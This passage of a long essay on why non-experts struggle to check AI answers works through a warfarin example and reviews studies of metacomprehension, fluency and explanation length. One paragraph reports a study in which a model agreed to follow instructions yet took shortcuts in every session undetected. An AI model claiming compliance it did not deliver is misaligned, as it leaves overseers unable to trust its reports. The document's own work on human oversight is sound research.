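The same mistake can belong to a different kind on a different page. Suppose the answer had opened by warning that ibuprofen and aspirin make bleeding more likely in people on warfarin. The ibuprofen line would then contradict the text, and the editor could object without knowing any pharmacology. With the chance of noticing back at 0.5, and the warning itself enough to justify sending the page back,

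0.6 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.30

or ten times the previous figure. The 0.5 assumes that the editor still has the warning in mind, more than a thousand words later. In Frick and Schüler's stories, about 70 words of background came between the two halves of the conflict, and readers who were looking for contradictions still missed 43% of them.

Few studies have tested whether people notice errors planted in AI answers. In the experiment by Friedman and colleagues, the wrong conclusions contradicted other parts of the text. This is the easiest kind of error for a non-expert to catch, yet people still missed many of them. That result fits the older work on contradictions, but the experiment did not test errors that only a specialist could recognize.

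Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, had people evaluate answers from several AI systems over three rounds of tasks. As the tasks grew denser, evaluators relied more on surface cues and let well-formed wrong answers pass. Partial matching would predict a similar result. But the study was mainly interpretive and didn't plant errors, so it didn't measure how often people missed them.

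AI systems can also make false statements about their own work, which no reader can check from the answer alone. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, told AI models to open files one at a time, without scripts or other shortcuts. One model, Claude Sonnet 4, agreed in all ten sessions but took a shortcut every time. Nine people who saw only the models' text correctly identified none of the 15 sessions in which a model had followed its instructions. The models in these tests are now old, but the difficulty doesn't depend on how capable the model is. If the warfarin page ended with a note that the AI system had checked every drug against current guidelines, the pharmacist would be no better able than the editor to tell whether it had. Either would need a record of what the system did.

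## How readers overestimate what they have understood

An editor who feels sure they understood the warfarin page has little reason to look anything up, but they may have misunderstood it. In the experiment by Glenberg and colleagues, most students who missed a contradiction in the longer texts still rated their understanding high.

Psychologists have studied the feeling of understanding in two ways. Some study metacomprehension, a reader's judgment of how well they have understood a text, by comparing that judgment with the reader's test score. Others study the illusion of explanatory depth, the belief that one can explain how something works in more detail than one can. They ask people how well they understand something, such as a zipper, and then have them explain it. People can have this illusion about things they have never read about.

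### Ranking texts by how well one understood them

In the standard metacomprehension experiment, which dates from the mid-1980s, people read several texts, predict how well they will do on a test of each, and then take the tests. Researchers compare each person's predictions with that person's scores, often using a statistic called gamma. It takes the texts two at a time. A pair is concordant if the text with the higher prediction also has the higher score, and discordant if it has the lower one. Pairs that tie on either measure don't count. Then

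gamma = (concordant − discordant) / (concordant + discordant)

which runs from −1, when every pair is in the wrong order, to +1, when every pair is in the right one.

Suppose the charity's editor reads four pages and takes a test on each.

| Page | Predicted score out of 10 | Actual score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| warfarin | 9 | 6 |
| insulin | 8 | 8 |
| vaccines | 7 | 4 |
| asthma inhalers | 5 | 5 |

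Four pages make six pairs. The editor wrongly expected to do better on warfarin than on insulin, and better on vaccines than on inhalers. The other four pairs are in the right order, so

gamma = (4 − 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.33

Most readers do slightly worse. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-linguistic effects of pre-reading prediction, cue encoding, and retrieval interval*, put the usual average at about 0.25 to 0.27. Adding 1 to gamma and halving the result gives the share of pairs in the right order:

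(1 + 0.27) / 2 = 0.635

A typical reader asked which of two texts they understood better is right about 64% of the time, ties aside, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Prinz, Golke and Wittwer (2020) combined 94 studies in *How accurately can learners discriminate their comprehension of texts?* and found an average correlation of 0.24 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.26) between readers' predictions of their comprehension and their test scores. Accuracy varied with the readers' level of education, when they made their predictions and the format of the test questions, among other things. In another meta-analysis, *Mind the Gap Between Comprehension and Metacomprehension*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) call learners "strikingly poor" at monitoring how well they understand texts.

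Readers can have a low gamma without being overconfident. The editor's predictions average 7.25 and the scores average 5.75. Subtracting the 1.5-point difference from every prediction would remove the average overestimate but leave gamma at 0.33. Xu and colleagues call how closely predicted scores match actual ones absolute accuracy, and the ability to tell better-understood texts from worse-understood ones relative accuracy. These closely resemble calibration and discrimination, but apply to texts instead of verdicts. An editor with time to reread only one of the four pages needs relative accuracy to choose the one they understood least.

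The 64% figure may slightly understate how well readers judge their own understanding. A test with only a few questions measures understanding imprecisely, which would by itself lower the correlation. The experiments also compare whole texts, while the editor may want to know which paragraph of a single page to reread. Readers could be better or worse at judging paragraphs.

### What readers judge by

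Readers can't inspect their own comprehension directly, so they infer it from cues. Some cues exist before they start reading, such as familiarity with the topic or interest in it. Others come from reading, such as how easy the text felt or how much of it they can recall.

Recall can mislead readers about how well they have understood a text. They may remember many of its statements (its textbase) without having connected them into a good situation model, which a comprehension test is supposed to measure by asking for inferences or applications. When Thiede and colleagues asked readers in 2010 what they had based their predictions on, most said how much of the text they could recall. Recall was a good basis only for those who had first written summaries after a delay.

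Effort can also mislead readers, who tend to think they have learned little when the work felt hard, although hard work can go with good learning. The editor might struggle through the paragraph on how the liver breaks down warfarin and spend the remaining time rereading it. The ibuprofen line was easy to read and concerns a drug the editor already knows, and both the ease and the familiarity suggest there is no need to return to it.

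Knowing more about a topic doesn't reliably prevent readers from overestimating what they have understood. Xu and colleagues describe a study in which readers with more prior knowledge learned more from a text but predicted their learning less accurately, perhaps because they relied on familiarity.

### Explaining how a zipper works

In an interview in *Self-regulated learning* about the meta-analysis by Prinz and colleagues, Hoffmann (2021) describes a common experience. Someone thinks they have understood a text, starts explaining it to another person, and suddenly doesn't know what to say.

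The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil studied a similar experience in a 2002 experiment, using devices and natural phenomena instead of texts. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood how 48 items, such as a can opener, work, and explained four of them. *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* (Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, 2011) describes when participants gave each rating.

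| Rating | What the person has just done | What the person rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | learned the scale and read the list of items | current understanding |
| 2 | written a step-by-step causal explanation | current understanding |
| 3 | answered a question that depends on knowing the mechanism | current understanding |
| 4 | read an expert's explanation | understanding before reading it |
| 5 | the same | understanding now |

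In a study by Rozenblit and Keil, participants rated their understanding of an item lower after trying to explain it than they had at the start. The researchers took this drop as a sign that the first ratings had been too high.

According to Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, the drop was much smaller for facts, such as the names of capital cities, and for narratives, such as film plots, and it was absent for procedures. People who explain how to make chocolate chip cookies, for example, don't then decide they understand it less well than they thought. A more recent thesis, *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, confirms the result for procedures but reports an illusion for familiar film plots.

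### Why mechanisms are easy to overrate

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) lists four causes that Rozenblit and Keil proposed for why people overestimate their understanding. One is that an explanation has no obvious end. Someone trying to name the capital of Peru either comes up with a name or doesn't, and a cookie recipe ends when the cookies are made. An explanation of how warfarin works could stop at "it thins the blood", or go on to the liver, vitamin K and the proteins that make blood clot. A person who knows only the first part may not realize there is more to know.

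A second cause is that people mistake knowing the names of the main parts for knowing how they work. The editor can use words such as "clot" and "dose" correctly and may take that for understanding clotting. People also overestimate how well they will remember what they have seen. Finally, they rarely explain complex things, so they seldom find out when they are unable to.

Silk-Eglit and Kurtz suspected that people appear to overestimate their understanding simply because they misinterpret the question. Someone asked how well they understand a zipper may think about what it does and how to use it, and only later discover that the researcher meant its mechanism. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz had 83 students rate their understanding of various objects and then explain a zipper and a hand-operated air pump. They told some students to base their first ratings on how the objects physically work, which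 eliminated the overestimate for the pump and reduced it for the zipper.

Zemla and Corral (2024), in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, found a similar confusion without asking for explanations. They showed 329 students pictures of 41 devices and asked them to rate how well they understood how each one worked. Half the students saw ordinary pictures, and their ratings averaged 5.37 out of 7. The rest saw the same devices opened up or taken apart, such as a car with its hood up, and their ratings averaged 4.22. The second group gave lower ratings to every device except a spray bottle, which both groups rated almost the same.

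Confusing a thing's function with its mechanism probably isn't the whole explanation. Rozenblit and Keil also found the illusion for natural phenomena such as earthquakes, which have no function to confuse with their mechanism, and they thought the confusion played only a small part. Their participants had also seen what a deep explanation looks like before giving their first rating, which should have made the question clearer.

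The editor is still likely to make this mistake. Someone who knows that warfarin prevents clots and ibuprofen eases pain knows what each drug is for, which is enough to make the page feel understandable but not to predict what happens when a patient takes both.

### Explaining one thing and doubting another

The usual interpretation of the falling ratings is that people discover gaps in their knowledge of what they are explaining. If so, explaining a zipper should make people doubt their knowledge of zippers but not of snow.

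*Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) reports three experiments on how people overestimate their understanding. In the first, 240 people rated their understanding of six devices, explained one of them, and then rated all six again. Their ratings fell for the device they had explained and for the other five.

Simply rating something twice might lower the second rating, so the next experiment, with 327 people, added a control group who copied out a description of a room. Their ratings also fell, by about half as much as those of the people who explained something. Many earlier experiments on the illusion had no such control group, so repeated rating may partly explain some of the drops they reported.

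In the third experiment, 264 people rated their understanding of a mix of devices, natural phenomena and political questions, such as how trade with China affects the average American. As before, explaining one topic lowered people's ratings of their understanding of the others, and by more than copying did. Strangely, people who explained how speedometers work or how snow forms rated their understanding of that topic higher afterwards, and their understanding of everything else lower.

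An earlier, unpublished set of experiments by Roeder and Nelson had similar results. People who tried to explain a flat tax, for instance, then felt they knew less about merit pay for teachers. Even explaining how to boil an egg could lower people's ratings of how well they understood other topics.

These results have two main interpretations. People may hold many separate illusions and come to doubt all of them after failing at one explanation, or the illusion may just be general overconfidence, which any humbling experience can reduce. Meyers and colleagues say the usual experiments can't tell these interpretations apart if no kind of knowledge is immune.

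*A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding* compares how well people thought they understood something with the quality of their explanation, as graded by ChatGPT. People with a larger gap between the two lowered their ratings of their understanding more, but this relationship held only for the item they had explained. Failing to explain something therefore seems to reveal a real gap in a person's knowledge of it, and also to make the person temporarily feel less knowledgeable about most other things. However, the thesis found no illusion of understanding when the items included common procedures.

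If this is right, an editor who tries to explain part of the warfarin page and becomes less confident has learned something about that part. Their wider loss of confidence doesn't show which particular line is doubtful. After explaining how a blood test works, for example, they might feel less sure of the whole page, including the many parts that are correct.

Lower confidence also doesn't guarantee a better decision. Fernbach and colleagues had linked political extremism to an illusion of understanding, but Crawford and Ruscio (2021) failed in three preregistered attempts to reproduce the expected move towards moderate views after asking people to explain complex policies. In an earlier experiment by Meyers and colleagues, people who had failed to explain an economic issue moved their opinions further towards a consensus of economists than towards the same consensus among members of the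 public. The same happened when people had only tried to explain how a helicopter takes off.

Feeling ignorant could help an editor by prompting a call to a pharmacist. It could also make matters worse, because an editor who regards the AI system as the expert may defer to it more than before.

### Explanations from a search engine or a chatbot

People in the zipper experiments had to rely on what they already knew. An overseer has a finished explanation on the screen, so they can also overestimate their understanding by mistaking what the explanation contains for what they know.

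In 2015 Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil reported that people who had searched the internet for explanations later rated their ability to explain unrelated topics more highly than people who hadn't searched. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, a 2026 essay, suggests that people may feel they know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI system. Zemla and Corral cite a study in which people thought they understood a phenomenon better after hearing that scientists understood it. In another, people who watched a video of a pilot landing a plane became more confident that they could land one safely, although a professional pilot called the video "100% useless".

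Chromik and colleagues looked for the illusion in people using explanations of an AI system's decisions. The system predicted the risk that a borrower would fail to repay a loan. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests, with red and blue shading to show how much each detail, such as the borrower's number of dependents, had raised or lowered the predicted risk. Participants then had to work out how the system behaved in general. A moderator guided 40 participants by video call, and 107 online workers did the study alone. Both groups repeatedly rated their understanding on a seven-point scale.

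| Stage just completed | Average rating, with a moderator | Average rating, alone |
|---|---|---|
| seeing the predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| writing down how the system works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| answering eight test questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| seeing their own results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

A rating of 4 meant that people thought they understood the relative importance of each kind of detail. Yet on average they answered only 2.85 of the eight questions correctly with a moderator and 2.66 alone. Guessing would have given 1.86, so they had learned something from the explanations, but less than they thought.

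The online workers lost confidence only when they saw their results. Writing an explanation did not reliably change their ratings, but it lowered the ratings of people who worked with a moderator. Those people spent about 11 minutes on the explanation, while the online workers spent about 7, so a hurried explanation may not expose much. Neither group became less confident while answering the test questions, although both got most of them wrong. The editor is in a worse position, because nobody checks the editor's verdicts unless a patient is harmed or a pharmacist happens to read the page.

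*Overconfidence without Understanding* reports a more direct test with a chatbot. The researchers asked 102 university students to predict how well they could explain the answers to four questions. Before predicting, one group asked for explanations from a custom version of ChatGPT whose replies the researchers controlled. A second group received the same texts directly, and a third received nothing. All the students then wrote explanations and rated them. The chatbot group showed the largest gap between their predictions and their later self-ratings, and wrote less accurate explanations than the group that received the texts directly.

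Since the texts were the same, the difference must come from how the students got them. Perhaps asking a question and getting an answer feels like working something out, or perhaps people read a chatbot's reply less carefully than an assigned text. The lower accuracy suggests that the students took in less, which fits the second explanation, though both could be true. If the three groups were equal in size, each had only about 34 students, so the result needs repeating with more people.

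This result matters for overseers because many of them request the answers they check. The editor, for example, may have asked the AI for the warfarin page and then asked follow-up questions. If the result holds up, an editor who did so would judge their own understanding of the page less accurately than someone who had received it from a colleague.

People can also misjudge work they have done with AI. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes two experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, with 246 and 452 participants, on logical reasoning problems like those in the American law school admission test. In the first, people who used a language model scored about 3 points above the normal level for the test but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. Weaker performers usually overestimate themselves the most when working without AI, but this difference between weak and strong performers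 shrank or disappeared when people used it.

But people don't always overestimate themselves after using AI. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports an experiment in which 704 people predicted their scores on a final test, with a maximum possible error of 6 points in either direction. On average, they underestimated their scores in every condition, by 0.93 points without AI and 0.53 points with AI and no further support. The differences between conditions were not statistically significant.

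Their confidence also helped to separate their right answers from their wrong ones. The measure, called AUC, is 0.5 when confidence separates them no better than chance and 1 when it separates them perfectly. AUC averaged 0.75 without AI and 0.70 with it, again with no significant difference across conditions. These averages exclude people who got every answer right or every answer wrong, who made up nearly half of each of these two groups.

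The results could differ from those of Fernandes and colleagues for several reasons, since the tests were different. People may also have a clearer idea of what they are predicting when asked about a short test than when asked how well they understand something. The experiment shows that using AI doesn't always lead to overestimation. Overestimation depends on what people are judging and how researchers ask about it.

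### Following an answer and knowing that it is true

Suppose the editor overcame all these problems, studied the warfarin page carefully and took a comprehension test on it. If one question asked what a patient with an aching joint should take, the correct answer would be "ibuprofen, with food", because a comprehension test measures whether answers match the text. The editor could get full marks, predict those marks exactly, and still approve the page's unsafe advice.

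Asking for a mechanism doesn't solve this, because an AI system can supply a mechanism as well. The page might continue:

> Warfarin works by blocking vitamin K, which the liver needs to make some of the proteins that clot blood. Ibuprofen does not act on vitamin K, so the two drugs do not interfere with each other.

The first sentence and the first half of the second are true, but the conclusion is false because ibuprofen makes bleeding more likely in other ways. It weakens the action of platelets, the blood cells that start a clot, and it can damage the stomach lining. The editor could learn this passage, explain it step by step, and rate their understanding of its claims highly, and that rating would be accurate. Participants in Rozenblit and Keil's procedure eventually compared their explanations with an expert's, but the editor can compare theirs only with the passage that needs checking.

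Understanding an answer is evidence that it is true only if people find true answers easier to understand than false ones. Some invented numbers show how much difference that might make. Say an AI system is right 95% of the time, so the odds that an answer is right are 19 to 1. If the editor can follow 90% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones, then after following an answer the odds are

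19 × (0.9 / 0.9) = 19

and nothing has changed. Now suppose that wrong answers are sometimes muddled, and the editor can follow only 80% of them:

19 × (0.9 / 0.8) ≈ 21.4

The chance that the answer is wrong falls from 5% to about 4.5%, which is hardly a reason to stop checking. Failing to follow an answer is more informative. The editor fails to follow 10% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, so the odds become

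19 × (0.1 / 0.2) = 9.5

and the chance that the answer is wrong nearly doubles, to about 9.5%. An editor who gets lost in a passage therefore has some reason to check it. But the ibuprofen line is perfectly clear, so it would never raise this alarm.

Few experiments have compared how well people think they understand true and false explanations. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* reports finding no earlier research that compared people's understanding of correct videos and videos containing misconceptions. Most metacomprehension research uses accurate texts because its purpose is to help students learn from them.

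An exercise that improves metacomprehension could therefore raise an editor's gamma without reducing false acceptances. It might still help indirectly, if an editor notices a gap in their understanding, consults a reliable source to fill it, and finds the warning about ibuprofen there.

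## When easy reading is taken for truth

The ibuprofen line is short and uses everyday words, so the editor reads it without effort. Psychologists use the word "fluency" for how easy something feels to read or process. People often treat fluency as a sign that a statement is true, but an AI system can write just as smoothly when it is wrong.

### Where the feeling of ease comes from

A statement can seem true partly because its words are easy to see. In a 1999 experiment, the psychologists Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colors that were easy or hard to read against a white background. People judged the hard-to-read statements true about half the time, about as often as they would by guessing, and the easy-to-read ones true more often.

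Repetition has a similar effect. People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen or heard it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Alice Dechêne and colleagues combined 51 studies of it in 2010 and found that people rated repeated statements about half a standard deviation truer than new ones. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average repeated statement scores higher than about 69% of new ones.

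Knowing the facts doesn't fully protect people from the effect of repetition. In 2015, Lisa Fazio and colleagues had people read false claims that contradict common knowledge, such as that the Atlantic is the largest ocean. Repeating a claim made it seem truer even to people who showed in a later test that they knew the right answer.

Daniel Oppenheimer reported in 2006 that needlessly long words made a text's author seem less intelligent. In *Uninformative photos can increase people's perceived knowledge of complicated processes*, people who saw a photo of a rainbow, for example, believed they knew more about how rainbows form, even though the photo explained nothing. The researchers suspect that the photo made related ideas come to mind more easily. A familiar layout, such as the warfarin page's list of steps, may work in much the same way.

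Treating ease as a sign of truth is often sensible. There are many ways to get a fact wrong, so people repeat true claims more consistently than false ones, and a claim that feels familiar is more likely than average to be right. Clear writing also used to be some evidence of knowledge, since people find it hard to explain clearly what they don't understand.

Both clues are weaker in an AI answer. A language model can explain a false claim as clearly as a true one, and it can repeat itself. If the warfarin page recommends ibuprofen in the list of steps and again in a closing summary, the second mention will feel familiar to the editor but add no evidence.

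### The easiness effect

Research on popular science comes closest to the editor's situation. In *The seduction of easiness*, Scharrer, Bromme and colleagues (2012) gave lay readers short arguments for scientific claims. Some versions were full of technical terms, and others used familiar words for the same things. Readers found the easier versions more persuasive, were more confident in their own evaluation, and were less inclined to turn to an expert. Psychologists call this the easiness effect.

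The effect also appears with real journalism. *Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers* (Fradera, 2017) describes an experiment in which Scharrer's group asked 73 people in Germany to help an imaginary friend with health questions, such as whether eating chillies lowers blood pressure. Each person read two articles written for medical experts and two from the popular press. After reading the popular articles, they agreed more with the claims and were less likely to say they needed an expert. Popular and specialist articles differ in more than difficulty, but the results match those of experiments that changed only the wording.

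The group later tested whether the effect holds when readers already have an opinion. *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts’ Evaluation of Scientific Claims* (2021) reports on 43 students who strongly believed that people cause climate change. Each student read four texts of about 240 words, two easy and two difficult. Half of the texts attributed climate change to a human cause, such as methane emissions, and half to a natural one, such as changes in the sun. The table gives average ratings on seven-point scales.

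| Rating after reading | Easy texts | Difficult texts |
|---|---|---|
| agreement with the claim | 4.40 | 3.87 |
| credibility of the author | 4.33 | 3.49 |
| trust in one's own judgment | 3.95 | 3.28 |
| wish to rely on an expert | 4.28 | 4.63 |

Within these averages, easy wording made a difference when the claim agreed with what the students already believed, but had no reliable effect when it didn't. The editor already thinks of ibuprofen as a safe remedy for aches, so the warfarin page's clear wording is likely to have its full effect on how the editor judges the line about ibuprofen.

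The students also explained their verdicts in a letter to an imaginary friend. About a third mentioned that a difficult text was hard to understand, while only a few mentioned that an easy text was easy. Readers may notice difficulty and allow for it, but not realize when ease influences them.

The easiness effect has two main explanations. Readers may infer from a simple text that the subject is simple, and so think they can judge it. Or the feeling of ease may directly make a claim seem more familiar and more true. If the first explanation were complete, telling readers that the subject is complex should remove the effect. Scharrer's group tried this in 2014, and it only reduced the effect.

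Other warnings have also had limited success. Scharrer, Paper and Stadtler, in *Watch Out*, gave 41 people without medical training short texts that promoted invented health claims. Some texts carried a label saying that independent fact-checkers disputed the content. The labels made readers more skeptical and more eager to consult an expert, but readers still found the easy texts more persuasive than the difficult ones.

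*A new dimension of simplified science communication* (2025) tested whether a lesson on the easiness effect would help students resist it. The 179 students watched four animated summaries of psychology studies, in either plain or technical language. Those who heard plain language rated the studies as more credible (5.16 against 4.56 out of 7) and felt better able to evaluate them (3.52 against 3.11), but were not reliably more willing to make a decision without further information. Some students had first watched a four-and-a-half-minute video that explained the effect and how to resist it, but the video made no significant difference to any of the ratings.

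In the largest experiment on the subject, reported in *Indicators of trustworthiness in lay-friendly research summaries*, Jonas, Kerwer and colleagues (2023) had 1,467 lay readers read four short summaries that varied in ease and scientific style. A more scientific style made the text and its author seem more trustworthy, but easier wording did not. This is good evidence that the easiness effect is less general than the smaller studies suggest. It is weaker evidence on whether people who read easy texts feel less need of an expert, which is a separate question from whether they trust the author.

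Easy reading may sometimes encourage people to look further. In a 2021 study by Kerwer and colleagues, people who read plain summaries were more interested in seeing the full article than people who read the scientific abstracts. An overseer who becomes interested and reads on could still find the missing warning.

An AI answer can also combine plain sentences with scientific features such as references and statistics. If both effects are real, each would make readers more likely to accept the answer. These experiments show that easy wording can increase acceptance, but they mostly didn't compare true claims with false ones, so they don't show how much worse readers become at telling the two apart.

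### Plain summaries that readers understand less well

Readers can find a text easy without being better informed by it. In *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had language models write six plain summaries for each of 50 biomedical abstracts that already had human-written ones. On average, the study's 150 readers, who had no medical training, rated the AI summaries about as simple, coherent and informative as the human ones. But they answered multiple-choice questions more accurately after reading the human summaries.

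The AI summaries scored as easier to read on standard readability formulas, which rely on features such as word and sentence length. A developer who checked only those scores and the readers' opinions would have seen no problem.

The readers' ratings had some value. Among responses that passed stricter quality checks, people who rated a summary more highly also tended to answer slightly more questions correctly. But only about a third of the complete responses passed those checks. The comparison between human and AI summaries used all the complete responses, including many from people who may not have read carefully. The AI summaries may also have left out facts needed to answer the questions.

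### How an explanation changes trust in an AI answer

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how much wording and length affect people's trust in AI answers. Their 301 participants each saw 40 questions with an AI model's answers, usually including explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

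The researchers also measured each model's own confidence. For a multiple-choice question, this was the probability the model assigned to the option it chose. For trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true". Participants never saw these numbers.

To measure calibration, the researchers grouped answers by confidence and compared the average confidence in each group with the share that were right. If people gave ten answers a 90% chance of being right and six were, the gap for that group would be 30 points. The table shows the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group. It also shows discrimination as an AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The last column shows the results when the explanation's wording matched the model's confidence.

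| AI model | Measure | Model's own confidence | People, usual explanations | People, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | gap in points | 10.4 | 26.4 | 15.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | AUC | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM2 | gap in points | 15.4 | 29.1 | 22.5 |
| PaLM2 | AUC | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | gap in points | 14.1 | 16.5 | 11.1 |
| GPT-4o | AUC | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

With the usual explanations, people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they rated the right answer higher about 60% of the time. The models' own probabilities were higher for the right answer at least 75% of the time, so the models had useful information that their explanations didn't convey.

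The gaps in calibration probably exaggerate how overconfident people are in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were uncertain. GPT-4o answered 85% of a set of 5,000 trivia questions correctly, but only 63% of the questions in the experiment, so someone who reasonably expected its usual accuracy would look overconfident. The choice of questions matters less for discrimination, which depends on how people rank the answers.

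### Why longer explanations seem more convincing

In a second set of experiments, an answer could begin with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and come with a long explanation, a short one or none. The median long explanation had between 64 and 115 words, depending on the model, and the median short one had between 24 and 34. Answers without an explanation had about nine words.

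People trusted an answer more when the wording was more confident. They also trusted answers with long explanations more than those with short ones, and answers with no explanation least. But long explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones (AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, not a reliable difference).

Fluency doesn't easily explain why people trusted longer explanations more, since a nine-word answer is the quickest to read and people trusted it least. Length may suggest effort or knowledge, because a person who can write a paragraph about an answer usually knows more than someone who can't. Steyvers and colleagues think participants processed the explanations shallowly and used length as a simple cue. They cite a 2023 study of peer review in which people found longer reviews more persuasive even when the extra length added no information.

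The reasons in an explanation could affect trust, as well as its length. Trust rose most between no explanation and a short one, and a short explanation gives people a reason to believe the answer. The answer may feel more plausible once they can picture why it might be true, which would still be a kind of fluency. Researchers could help separate these possibilities by adding empty sentences to an explanation while keeping its reasons and reading difficulty the same.

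Although readers trust longer answers more, they don't necessarily miss more errors as answers get longer. Friedman and colleagues found that readers caught the most errors in medium-length answers, though the evidence was weak. But people also tend to prefer longer answers, so systems trained on their preferences may learn to write more than readers need.

### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

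Since people respond so strongly to phrases such as "I am not sure", a model could use them when its own confidence is low. The last column of the table estimates how much this would help. Participants saw a mix of confident and doubtful versions, and the researchers later based the estimate on only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. No participant used a system that adapted its wording. For GPT-3.5, "not sure" counted as a match when the probability was 65% or less, and "sure" when it was above 75%.

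People's confidence then became a better guide to which answers were right, although the model's own probabilities still separated right answers from wrong ones more accurately. The researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data, which makes the method look better than it is. But even averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the AUC was about 0.65 and the gap was 20 points, both better than with the usual explanations. A further experiment with 81 people and differently worded explanations gave similar results.

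Participants learned from matched wording which answers to doubt, but it didn't help them answer the questions themselves, because they lacked the knowledge to correct the model. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants gave their own answer after seeing the model's, and chose the same option 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

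Sometimes an overseer only needs to know what to doubt. The editor doesn't have to work out what patients on warfarin should take for joint pain, because a pharmacist can answer that. A note of uncertainty beside the ibuprofen line would show the editor what to ask, but a general "I am somewhat sure" at the top of a 2,000-word page would not.

The method also depends on the model assigning low probabilities to its wrong answers. If a model assigned a high probability to the ibuprofen advice, matched wording would introduce it with "I am sure", and the editor would probably trust the advice more. The three models in these experiments are now old, and the researchers tested only short answers to single questions, so the size of the benefit for long answers from current systems is unknown.

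### Tone and style

An AI system can also question its readers, walk them through the evidence or state the facts. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) compared eight such styles in *It Matters How You Say It*. They asked 98 people to judge whether 40 general-knowledge claims were true. After a first guess, people could request advice and change their answers.

Advice raised accuracy from 56% to 72% overall, but the effect varied greatly by style. Stating the key evidence directly and explaining it step by step both helped. Asking probing questions about missing information did not reliably improve accuracy. Yet people became more confident after every style of advice, including the questions. Perhaps just thinking about a claim for longer made them feel surer of their answer.

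Participants also preferred a style that didn't reliably help them. Their favorite gave related facts that drew attention away from the point at issue. For a claim about when someone discovered nitrogen, for example, it described how a physician named the gas and what he observed about it. One participant praised this style as "quick and uncomplicated". Developers who chose a style by asking people which they liked would pick this one over styles that made people more accurate.

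Another style of advice contained deliberate absurdities, such as a remark about the noble gases' high social standing. People who received it were about as accurate as those who got the evidence directly. The obvious nonsense might have made them read more carefully, but a simpler explanation is that it made them more suspicious. Since 65% of the claims were false, suspicion alone would raise their scores, even if they were no better at telling true claims from false ones.

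The researchers wrote the advice themselves and tested each style on only five claims, so the ranking of styles is tentative. The rise in confidence is a firmer result because it appeared with all eight styles.

### Making the text harder to read

If ease makes people too trusting, a little difficulty might make them think. The idea became popular after a 2007 experiment by Adam Alter and colleagues. They gave 40 students three problems with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Of the students who read the problems in an ordinary font, 90% got at least one wrong, compared with 35% of those who read them in a hard-to-read font.

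Later attempts to repeat the result mostly failed. In 2015, Andrew Meyer and colleagues pooled the original data with 16 replications, covering more than 7,000 people in total. They found that people took slightly longer to answer when the font was hard to read, but the font had no effect on how many problems they solved. They also looked for conditions in which a difficult font might help, such as among people with higher cognitive ability, and found none.

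In 2018, Heping Xie and colleagues found something similar when they combined studies of learning from texts, with about 3,000 learners in total. Harder-to-read text didn't improve what people remembered or how well they applied it, although they tended to take longer and to think they had learned less. So printing the warfarin page in a faint gray font would probably slow the editor down without making the ibuprofen line more noticeable.

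Difficult words might make readers more cautious than a difficult font does, since readers of Scharrer's technical texts agreed less and wanted an expert more. But difficult wording could make an overseer doubt right answers as well as wrong ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an editor accepts 95% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones when the wording is plain, and that technical wording lowers both rates by 15 percentage points. Among 100 answers, 95 of them right, technical wording would lead the editor to accept 3.25 wrong answers instead of 4, but to reject 19 right ones instead of 4.75.

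Technical wording would also defeat the purpose of the page, which patients have to understand. The pharmacist could check a technical version before the AI system simplified it, but someone would then have to check that the simplification hadn't introduced an error.

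## What expertise adds, and when help for novices hinders experts

The pharmacist stops at the ibuprofen line because they know a fact that the editor doesn't. Experts know more facts than beginners and also organize their knowledge differently, which affects what they notice.

### What experts see

In 1973 the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess positions from real games to a master, a strong club player and a beginner. Each player looked at a position for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory. At the first attempt, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. When the pieces were arranged randomly, the master did about as badly as the others, so a better general memory can't explain the difference. Chase and Simon concluded that the master had learned thousands of common groups of pieces and could remember each group as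 a single item.

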